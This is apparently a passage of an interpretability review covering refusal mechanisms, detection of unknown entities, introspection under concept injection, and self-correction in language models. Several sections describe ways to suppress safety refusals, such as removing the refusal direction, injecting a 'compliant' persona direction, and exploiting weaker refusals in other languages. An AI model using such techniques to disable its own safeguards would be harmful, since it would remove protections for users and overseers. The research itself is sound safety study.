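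They then limited safety training to the neurons in the base model's refusal set. In Llama-3-8B, this lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 50% to an average of 5.5%, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random neurons. The refusal neurons were therefore a better starting point, but training random neurons also produced a good deal of refusal. With a different training method, random neurons in Qwen worked just as well.

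*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, for which Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace ran most of the experiments, also suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 comes partly from pretraining and partly from post-training. Harm directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, while directions taken from any stage of post-training had a much stronger one. Most likely, pretraining produces the recognition of harm and a weak, unreliable tendency to refuse, and post-training strengthens that tendency and changes how the model carries it out.

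### Persona

A model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation, can also affect whether a refusal signal reaches the output. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a "compliant" persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. However, more than half of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and these often made little sense. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, but adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 43%. The persona direction therefore seems to act after the model has computed a refusal signal but before that signal affects the reply.

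Zhong and Li's main evidence is that removing the persona direction restored refusals. Removing it at layer 20 returned the refusal rate to 97%, but they had added the direction at that same layer, so the removal just cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because they had not yet added it there. The result at layer 22 is more informative because layers 21 and 22 had already processed the persona signal by then. Removing the direction there still brought the refusal rate back to 86%, while removing a random direction left it at 2%.

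The "persona" direction may partly capture refusal rather than persona. To compute it, Zhong and Li contrasted instructions to answer every question in full with instructions to withhold information, some of which explicitly told the model to refuse. The direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18, so it was not just the reverse of refusal. Still, the experiment shows that a strong push towards answering can override refusal at a late stage, but does not show that a model's ordinary persona does so.

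### Recognition and refusal across languages

Models often refuse a request in English but answer the same request in another language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examined this in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and several Indian languages. The harm directions in the middle of the network were nearly the same in all six languages tested, with cosine similarities of about 0.9 between English and the others. The change that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to these directions and was largest in the last layers.

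Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward blocks consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each language, the paper identified the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between the English set and the Indian-language sets was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 at the last layer. The model therefore seems to recognise harm in a shared way across languages but to write its refusals through different experts in each language.

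The paper concludes that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. That goes a little too far. The harm signal for the Indian languages pointed the same way as the English one but was only about 60 to 67% as strong, and a weaker signal could also lead to fewer refusals.

The attention heads in the last layer also suppress refusal, and the experts in that layer promote it with almost equal strength. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and made its predictions of ordinary text only slightly worse. Editing or removing the individual heads that seemed most responsible had no effect, although many of the replies in those tests ended before the model had either refused or complied.

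A similar pair of opposing parts appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% of those in English. The opposing attention was at layer 40, and the experts that wrote the refusal were at layer 47.

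## Default answers that evidence switches off

A model may decline a question because some part of it has detected a problem. Or it may decline by default and answer only when another part switches the default off. The two kinds of model behave the same in ordinary use, since both answer a question about a famous athlete and decline one about an invented athlete. The table shows where they differ.

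| Situation | Declining is the default | Answering is the default |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the name | Recognition switches off declining | The model answers |
| The model doesn't recognise the name | The model declines | A signal of unfamiliarity switches on declining |
| An experimenter removes both signals | The model declines | The model answers |

The default also affects how a model comes to invent an answer. False recognition can switch off a default of declining, whereas a model that answers by default invents an answer whenever the signal of unfamiliarity fails to appear.

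Researchers have described models declining by default to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Similarly, they have found that a model answers "No" by default when asked whether someone has tampered with its activations.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

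For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they then calculated, at the last token of the name,

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names. A feature might separate known players from unknown ones well but do badly on songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. The best ones worked for all four. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "20 Angry Men".

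The researchers tested whether these features affect refusals by putting 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

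These results don't clearly show that Gemma declines by default, though they are often cited as evidence that it does. In the edited model, an unfamiliar name should produce neither a signal of recognition nor one of unfamiliarity, and the model then declined much less often. According to the table, this should happen if answering is the default. Alternatively, the unknown-entity feature could be the default that recognition normally switches off, in which case the edit removed the default. But adding the known-entity feature should then have reduced refusals a good deal, and it didn't. Another reason for caution is that the researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream's own.

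The unknown-entity direction also affects how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather information from a name's tokens into its last token, and later heads copy facts about the name from there to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction lowers the later heads' attention to the name. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small similarly change what later heads copy by changing where those later heads attend.

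The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found changed refusals in the chat model. The model could therefore recognize names before post-training, and post-training seems to have connected that recognition to refusing.

### Recognition as an off switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers studied the same behaviour in 2025 with attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarises their finding that the model declines to answer by default and that features for recognised names suppress this default.

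This arrangement explains some invented answers without requiring a part of the model that invents them. Recognising a name and recalling a fact about it are separate steps, so the model can do the first and fail at the second. If a name is just familiar enough to switch off the default answer, but the model recalls no relevant fact, it makes up a plausible answer.

### A model that attempts an answer by default

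Kazei found the opposite arrangement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei asked the model 784 factual questions about well-known matters, obscure ones and events after its training data ended. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer 147.

All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the training data ended, nearly all of which name a year. On the 296 questions about earlier events, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. When Kazei asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor. Not knowing the answer was evidently not enough to make this model decline. A recent date seems to have triggered the refusals, though the model declined only about a third of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly.

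Kazei then searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features for any that mark the two kinds of failure, refusals and invented answers. Feature 2191 was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. It promotes the word "As", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found no similar feature for invented answers, where the strongest features reflected topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that the model attempts an answer by default, and that this attempt produces an invented answer when the fact is missing.

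The search could have missed such a marker because the autoencoder was trained on the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. The 156 wrong answers without a refusal are better evidence for the default.

Kazei also pushed the model's state at the last token of the prompt towards or away from declining, using 30 questions of each kind. The pushes in the table were about as long as the state vector.

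| Original outcome | What the table reports | Pushed away from declining | No push | Pushed towards declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | Share declined | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Share declined | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Right answer | Share right | 93% | 100% | 57% |

When Kazei pushed the model away from declining, most of its refusals became wrong answers, so in those cases the model hadn't been withholding facts it could have given. Pushing it toward declining made 97% of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but most of them still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to write the same opening words, without changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins much more than whether the model declines.

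Even so, the decision depends on more than the wording of the question. A probe on the model's state before it began to reply predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier that used only features of the question.

Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has, and groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma and Claude as models that decline by default, because it declined 97.5% of the later questions it failed to answer correctly. But a model that answers by default and reacts strongly to recent dates would behave the same way, so the figure doesn't establish Llama's default. Kazei also notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and finds no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues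 quote the Gemma 2 report as recommending training data that encourages refusals, to limit invented facts. Post-training is a plausible cause, but comparing three model families can't separate its effect from the effects of their other differences.

### Concept injection

A default answer can also determine what a model reports about its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) introduced concept injection, the injected-thought test described earlier. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

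*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar and colleagues (2026), examines how an open model, Gemma3-27B, does this. For a concept such as bread, the researchers computed

**v** = (activation on "Tell me about bread") − (average activation for 100 unrelated words).

The experimenters added 4**v** to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62. They told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so in half the trials. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed to detect an injected thought.

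Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 38% of trials on average. The rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts (100% for "garlic") and zero for 63 (including "silk"). After an injection of "irony", Gemma reported noticing nothing, though its reply was largely about irony. An injected concept can therefore affect what the model writes without the model reporting it.

Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the tampering. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model can name the concept without any access to its own state. But the concept of bread doesn't suggest tampering, so a "Yes" when the model is asked about tampering needs another explanation. Macar and colleagues cite Morris and Plunkett, who consider detection the strongest existing test of whether a report depends on the internal state it describes.

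The model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the researchers left out the explanation and asked only whether it noticed anything unusual. When they rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, it still detected injections and raised no false alarms, so it was not saying "Yes" just to bring up the concept.

The researchers found no false alarms with prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but some higher numbers made the model report thoughts that nobody had injected. "Trial 30" reliably made it report thoughts about apples.

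### Does injection just push the answer towards "Yes"?

The simplest objection is that injection disrupts the model and weakens whatever answer it was about to give. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tested this on a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and several smaller ones, asking about injected thoughts and also whether the model believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Stronger injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" on both questions, and the effect varied across layers in much the same way.

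According to Godet, a model certain of "No" starts with its "Yes" logit far below its "No" logit, while in a badly disrupted model the difference between them is close to zero on average. Almost any large disturbance therefore moves the answer towards "Yes". At some strengths, the disturbance flips the answer to the question about thoughts but not the answer to the arithmetic question, so counting answers alone can give a false impression of detection.

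A reader who repeated the test on Gemma 2 27B reported a less uniform pattern. Injecting "logic" moved the answer about injected thoughts towards "Yes" but not the answer to the control question. The results for other concepts looked more like a general shift in both answers.

*Introspection or entropy?* also tested open models by injecting one concept and asking about a different one, for example injecting "oceans" and asking about masquerades. The models said "Yes" about as often as when the question named the injected concept. This is good evidence that their "Yes" did not depend on reading the content of the injection. It is weaker evidence that they failed to detect the injection, because a model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content could also say "Yes" to both questions.

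Godet then ran a test in which the model had to locate the injection rather than answer "Yes" or "No", and it performed above chance. Godet wrote that this had changed a sceptical view "quite a bit", and suggested that the models may be limited less by their ability to detect injections than by their willingness to report them.

Macar and colleagues report several pieces of evidence against explaining detection as a general push towards "Yes". They identified the 200 transcoder features that most directly promoted "Yes" over "No". Resetting these features to their values without an injection barely changed detection, and copying their values from injected runs into normal ones produced almost no detection. They also swapped concepts' components along the direction that separates often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones. For often-detected concepts, this lowered detection from 66%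 to 39%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it to 44%, so no single direction carries the whole signal.

These tests are stronger evidence against a single "say yes" direction than against Godet's explanation, which needs no particular direction. Disturbances in opposite directions could both weaken a confident "No", so Godet's explanation also fits the finding that a vector and its reverse can both trigger detection. It fits the differences between concepts less well. If only the amount of disturbance mattered, longer vectors should be easier to detect, but Macar and colleagues report that length does not explain which concepts the model notices.

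### Gates that hold the answer at "No"

To find the parts responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later MLP block with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 block lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when its output was copied from an injected run into a normal one.

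They then used transcoders to divide the MLP computation into features, and ranked the features by direct logit attribution. They took the 200 that most favoured "No" over "Yes" as candidate gates. The highest-ranked was feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959).

This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the researchers inject more of the vector or more of its reverse, so a plot of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

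A single feature that reads the injected direction cannot respond like this, because its input rises when the vector points one way and falls when it points the other. The response needs an earlier stage. Suppose one earlier feature responds to positive amounts of the vector and another to negative amounts, and both suppress the gate. Let *x* be the injection strength:

gate = max(0, 4 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)).

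| Injection strength *x* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for positive amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Feature for negative amounts | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Macar and colleagues found features that behave like those in the middle rows and called them evidence carriers. Each is more active the stronger the injection along its preferred direction. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Evidence carriers are most common at layer 38, right after the injection, and the gates are between layers 45 and 61.

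To test the gates, the researchers kept the injection but set the gates to the values they have without one. This turns the gates back on, although the paper calls it ablation. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers ran the model without an injection but set the gates to the values they have with one, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore necessary for most detections and sufficient for some.

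Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials before the reset and 46.2% after it. Most of the information about the concept evidently reaches the output without passing through the gates.

The evidence for the carriers comes mainly from their effect on the gate. The doubling of a gate's activation mentioned earlier came from removing all the carriers of L45 F9959. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, many related to the injected concept, so removing them all may nearly undo the injection. Removing just the top 5% already raised the gate's activation substantially, which is more informative. Removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, so no small group of them is essential to detection.

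The gate is also a poor predictor of which concepts the model will detect. Its correlation with the detection rate was −0.228, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Removing the carriers raised its activation even for "monuments", a concept the model never detected. An injection can suppress L45 F9959 too weakly, or suppress too few of the other gates, to change the answer.

This circuit is good evidence that some parts determine whether another signal affects the answer, as the localised-control reading predicts, but it doesn't show that any of them switches on or off suddenly. In the small model above, every feature responds in proportion to its input until it reaches zero, and fixed connections are enough to produce the upside-down V.

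### Unusual text

Lederman and Mahowald propose that an injection could also be detectable because it makes ordinary text improbable to the model. A model pushed towards the concept of bread may assign an unexpectedly low probability to a prompt about an experiment, and report an anomaly for that reason. It would then be responding to a mismatch between its altered state and the text, without detecting that the alteration is internal.

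According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that this explains only some of the behaviour, and that models often detect an anomaly and then name the wrong concept. The second finding is consistent with the separate routes for detection and naming in Gemma.

The gate circuit is compatible with their proposal. An evidence carrier could respond to the injected vector itself or to the surprise that the vector creates when the model processes the rest of the prompt. Some carriers respond to emphatic interjections, which often express surprise in ordinary text, but this only hints that they respond to surprise.

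### Where the default "No" comes from

The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The upside-down V in L45 F9959 was also much weaker in that model. Post-training therefore seems to have developed the gate, not just taught the model to describe the activity of an existing one.

OLMo-3.1-32B's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, which made it possible to find out which stage reduced false alarms. The model still raised many after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. False alarms fell to almost zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

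Macar and colleagues then trained the supervised checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model claimed to detect thoughts more often when there were none.

| Further training of OLMo | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
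| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| Preference training with reversed labels | −21.8 |

Exposure to the better replies alone did not help, so the comparison between better and worse replies evidently matters. The subject of the training data seems to matter less. Training only on multilingual data produced a gap of 14.9 points, and training only on mathematics produced a gap of 7.8.

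The effect was much smaller in Gemma. The best version that the researchers trained from its base model reached a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own chat model. A different setting of the same method gave −4.9. Some other part of Google's post-training must matter a lot. The researchers did not identify how preference training produces the change.

The fall in false alarms suggests that preference training may mainly establish a reliable default of "No", which an injection can then switch off. A model that already outputs "Yes" at random has no stable default for the injection to change.

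### Removing the refusal direction

Post-training also teaches many models to deny having thoughts or feelings, which could hide detections. To test this, Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma. They halved the usual injection strength because the edited model became incoherent at higher strengths.

| Gemma3-27B | Detects the injection | Detects it and names the concept | False alarms |
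|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Removing the refusal direction also widened the gap between detections and false alarms in four other models, although OLMo improved little except at particular settings. Removing a random direction of the same size generally didn't help. In Gemma, the upside-down V remained after the refusal direction was removed, so the gate and the refusal direction affect the answer at least partly separately.

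Godet's objection still applies despite the larger gap. Suppose an injection only pushes the answer towards "Yes", and a habit of denial normally outweighs that push. Removing the habit would raise reported detections far more than false alarms, because runs without an injection have no such push. Genuine detection that the model had been denying could produce the same numbers.

A further experiment supports the idea that denial is the obstacle to detection. The researchers fine-tuned five chat models on about 1,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply described a functional counterpart to human feelings and the rejected one denied having one. Detection improved in all five models, and false alarms stayed close to zero. Training on an emotional style raised false alarms sharply, and training on tentative language made no difference.

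Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose work Macar and colleagues also describe, found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected the concept into an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before the model replied. The model usually said "No", although its middle layers already contained a signal in favour of "Yes". Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

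Direct training can raise detection further. Macar and colleagues trained one constant vector to make Gemma answer correctly on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points, still without false alarms. The vector itself suppressed L45 F9959, and features in later layers contributed more to detection. A trained model that reports injections accurately may therefore use a different mechanism from the untrained model.

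### Is this monitoring?

For injected vectors, the gates and their carriers meet the loose definition of an internal monitor. Resetting the gates can link a report to a particular part because it keeps the altered state while holding the candidate monitor fixed. The reset removed about three quarters of the detections, so other parts must account for the rest.

The strict conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* require an internal record *that* the model is in the state. A gate that turns off when something disturbs the residual stream may not be such a record. Its turning off could equally indicate that the input is unusual, or that the usual reason for answering "No" has weakened.

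"Anomaly detection" is therefore a safer name than "introspection" for what the circuit does. Even that name may be too specific, because many of the gate features are active in ordinary text just before or during negative answers to questions. If they support "No" in general, an injection that suppresses them should also weaken "No" on unrelated questions, as Godet found in smaller models. An experimenter could check this by injecting the same concepts while asking whether 1 + 1 = 3, and measuring whether the same gates' activations fall as much.

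## How models check and correct their own output

The gate in Gemma3-27B responds to an injected vector. In ordinary use nothing is injected, and mistakes are things like a wrong sum or an answer that strays from the question. Models sometimes write "wait" partway through a reply and then change course, as if one part had checked another part's work. But the model may have noticed the mistake by reading its own text the same way it would read anyone else's.

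These two explanations are hard to separate because the text so far determines every activation in a transformer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this when they put a model's own earlier answer in a prompt, since the model's state after reading the answer is the same as after writing it in the same context. Separating the two explanations requires the test for a monitor described earlier, which changes the model's state while keeping the text the same.

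### Three heads that confirm a right answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which they could guess how the model would check its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown puzzle, which involves combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. The trained model lists its attempts and marks each one. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, it marks failed attempts "(not 28)" and marks 40 × 14 / 20 "(this works)".

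They first looked near the output. At each layer, they trained a probe to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. Its accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They then picked the MLP neurons whose output directions were closest to the probe's. Some of these neurons promote words such as "success" and "correct", while others promote words such as "failed" and "incorrect", often in Chinese. Switching off the "success" neurons lowered the model's confidence in correct attempts, but it still wrote "this works".

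Next, the researchers looked for attention heads that could compare an attempt with the target in the prompt. When the model had just written the right result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target. The researchers call these previous-token heads, because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. They ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" neurons, using a variant of the composition score described earlier.

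In a test on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved, disabling all 33 heads almost always stopped it from confirming correct solutions. Disabling only three heads, all in layer 17, had about the same effect. The model then marked right answers as wrong and kept searching. Most of the "success" neurons also became nearly inactive, linking the heads to these neurons.

The heads compare one written number with another but don't check the arithmetic. In a sample output from Lee and colleagues, the model miscalculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, then correctly adds "(not 28)".

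The three heads are only part of the mechanism, since other ways of ranking heads produced different small sets, and disabling those sets also stopped the check. In the base model, disabling the 33 heads had a similar effect and disabling the three had a weaker one, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened a check that already existed. A general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually marked the right answer as wrong at first, but then wrote "Wait" and accepted the answer.

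Lee and colleagues limit their claim to problems that state the result in the prompt, and most problems don't. But in *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similarly shallow comparison in arithmetic word problems. They asked four small models whether worked solutions were valid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16", and others contained the right sum followed by a different final answer. The models relied heavily on "consistency heads", which check whether the numbers in the solution match. This check would miss the error if a solution gave 16 as both the sum and the final answer.

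Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the models check a solution in their middle layers, before the higher layers have finished computing the sum. Signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones, so the check can't use that result. When the researchers added activations from higher layers to lower ones, making the computed sum available to the check, the models detected errors much better.

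### Signals of correctness that a probe can read

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) could also read the correct result of a three-digit addition from a model's activations, even when the model wrote a wrong one. Their classifiers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right. When the researchers used them to pick out faulty steps for the model to redo, its accuracy on word problems improved.

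In models trained to reason at length, internal activations can indicate whether an answer will be right before the model states it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the models' reasoning into passages that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. In an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, the probe was 79% accurate at the end of a passage and only 14 percentage points less accurate a tenth of the way through.

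Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer reached 85%. This saved about 24% of the tokens and barely changed accuracy, which was 88.2% compared with 88.6% without early stopping. The model had evidently kept going after its activations contained good evidence that it had finished. They conclude that the model has this information but doesn't fully use it.

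But the researchers trained the probe on thousands of graded answers, and the experiment doesn't show that a later part of the model responds to the same signal, which a working check would require.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use such a signal to correct mistakes. Their probe distinguished Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions from its right ones with a score of 0.95, where chance is 0.5. The model's own stated confidence was nearly the same for both, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Four attempts to exploit the signal did little or made things worse:

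- Subtracting the probe's error direction while the model worked raised accuracy from 53% to at most 56%.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 12 was right.
- Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%.
- Blending in hidden states from a correct solution, in equal parts, lowered accuracy from 65% to zero.

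Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The second result suggests instead that the probe largely detects hard problems. A measure of difficulty would separate right answers from wrong ones across many problems, but it couldn't help choose between 12 answers to the same problem. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the signal, though, because wrong attempts had higher error scores on average than right attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts averaged 0.48 and right ones 0.28 in this model, but the difference was much smaller in a larger model, at 0.50 and 0.45.

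The last result is weak evidence that the signal has no effect, because mixing the states of two different solutions could ruin the model's output regardless of what the error signal does. In addition, all four tests measured accuracy, and a signal might affect whether a model expresses doubt without making it better at mathematics.

### A signal that the model uses

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found a signal that affects a model's judgement of its answers. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

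A probe on the model's state at the line break just after the answer could predict which wrong answers the model would reject. The probe scored at least 0.89, while the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer scored 0.72. The model must have computed this signal before it was asked to judge the answer, because that request comes later in the prompt. In the earlier study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues had found that copying the state at the same position from a high-confidence question into a low-confidence one raised the confidence that the model went on to state.

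To test whether the signal affects error detection, the researchers replaced the answer's input vectors with averages. The model then lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break, at layer 30 alone, recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the state at certain later positions recovered none of it, even though probes could also read the signal there.

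Removing the state at the line break had no effect by itself. In the middle layers, removing it together with the state at the last token of the answer did more damage than removing the last token's state alone, so the two positions seem to carry the signal redundantly.

### Recovery under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report the clearest apparent case of a model correcting itself against interference in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added the direction of an unrelated feature to the residual stream at every token each model wrote. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored every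 attempt.

In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, losing points partly because it still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, and they count a reply only if its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1%. No model started again in the 7,892 trials without steering. The count excludes replies that returned to the question without announcing it, so it may miss other kinds of recovery.

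### Does the model respond to the steering or to the text?

Steering changes the model's internal state, which in turn changes the text it writes. McKenzie and colleagues separated these two effects with a prefilling control. They took the openings of off-topic replies written under steering and had the same model continue each one without steering.

| Condition | Replies that started again | New attempts that improved |
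|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, first 500 characters supplied | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters supplied | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters supplied | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters supplied | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, nothing supplied | 2–3% | about 50% |

In the unsteered runs, off-topic text alone was enough to make the model start again. The model restarted more often in these runs than under steering, which is the opposite of what we would expect if restarts depended on detecting the steering. The size of the difference is uncertain because the openings had to come from long off-topic replies, which excluded prompts on which the steered model had recovered early. The control shows that no internal signal is needed to explain the restart, but it doesn't rule out that one contributes when steering is present.

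The model often stays on the subject afterwards even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. The words it has just written might be enough to keep it there. In the matched-prefix control, the researchers compared the average relevance of what the model wrote in three conditions across 447 recoveries.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered, nothing supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered, after on-topic text as long as the corrected part of the reply | 30.4 |
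| Steered, the model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Supplying on-topic text raised the score about 22 points above the first condition, and the model's own text after a correction scored about 46 points above it, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest three explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than general on-topic text, starting again may activate other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the steering itself as a cue to what it should suppress.

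The choice of episodes could also explain some of the difference. All 447 were recoveries, so by definition their last attempts improved on their first. In the second condition, the continuations of the supplied text were not selected for improvement. A fairer comparison would restart the steered model from its own correction several times and score every continuation, including the failures.

### The 26 features

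McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They paired the same replies with the right question and with the wrong one, and selected 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero lowered the share of steered replies that started again from 7.4% to 5.5%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity slightly increased both, to 7.9% and 4.2%. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features lowered restarts from 9.6% to 5.9%. Recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 replies in each condition, that is a drop from roughly 12 recoveries to 9.

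The features therefore contribute to restarts, though about three quarters of restarts on the original questions happen without them. The researchers first called them "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers commented on it. Only 14 of the 26 features were reliably more active on off-topic text. The features' automatic labels, which are often unreliable, include one for acknowledgments sections. Removing only the features that were more active on *on-topic* text also reduced restarts, which wouldn't happen if the set worked simply as a detector. McKenzie and colleagues claim only that removing the set reduces explicit self-correction.

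A model can also learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a model goes off topic, says so and starts again. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its new attempts were no more likely to improve on the first. An instruction to stop and get back on track similarly raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% without much change in how often the restarts succeeded.

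### Monitoring competing beliefs

The inserted-belief experiment mentioned earlier, from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026), comes closer to testing whether a model checks its own internal state. "Belief" here means a concept that the model's state encodes, whether or not the model treats it as true. If a prompt asserts that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the beliefs "Paris" and "New York" compete.

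The researchers measure a belief's strength by copying a hidden state into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then check whether the resulting text mentions Paris or New York. A belief's strength, or dominance, is the share of hidden states, across layers and positions, from which they can recover it this way.

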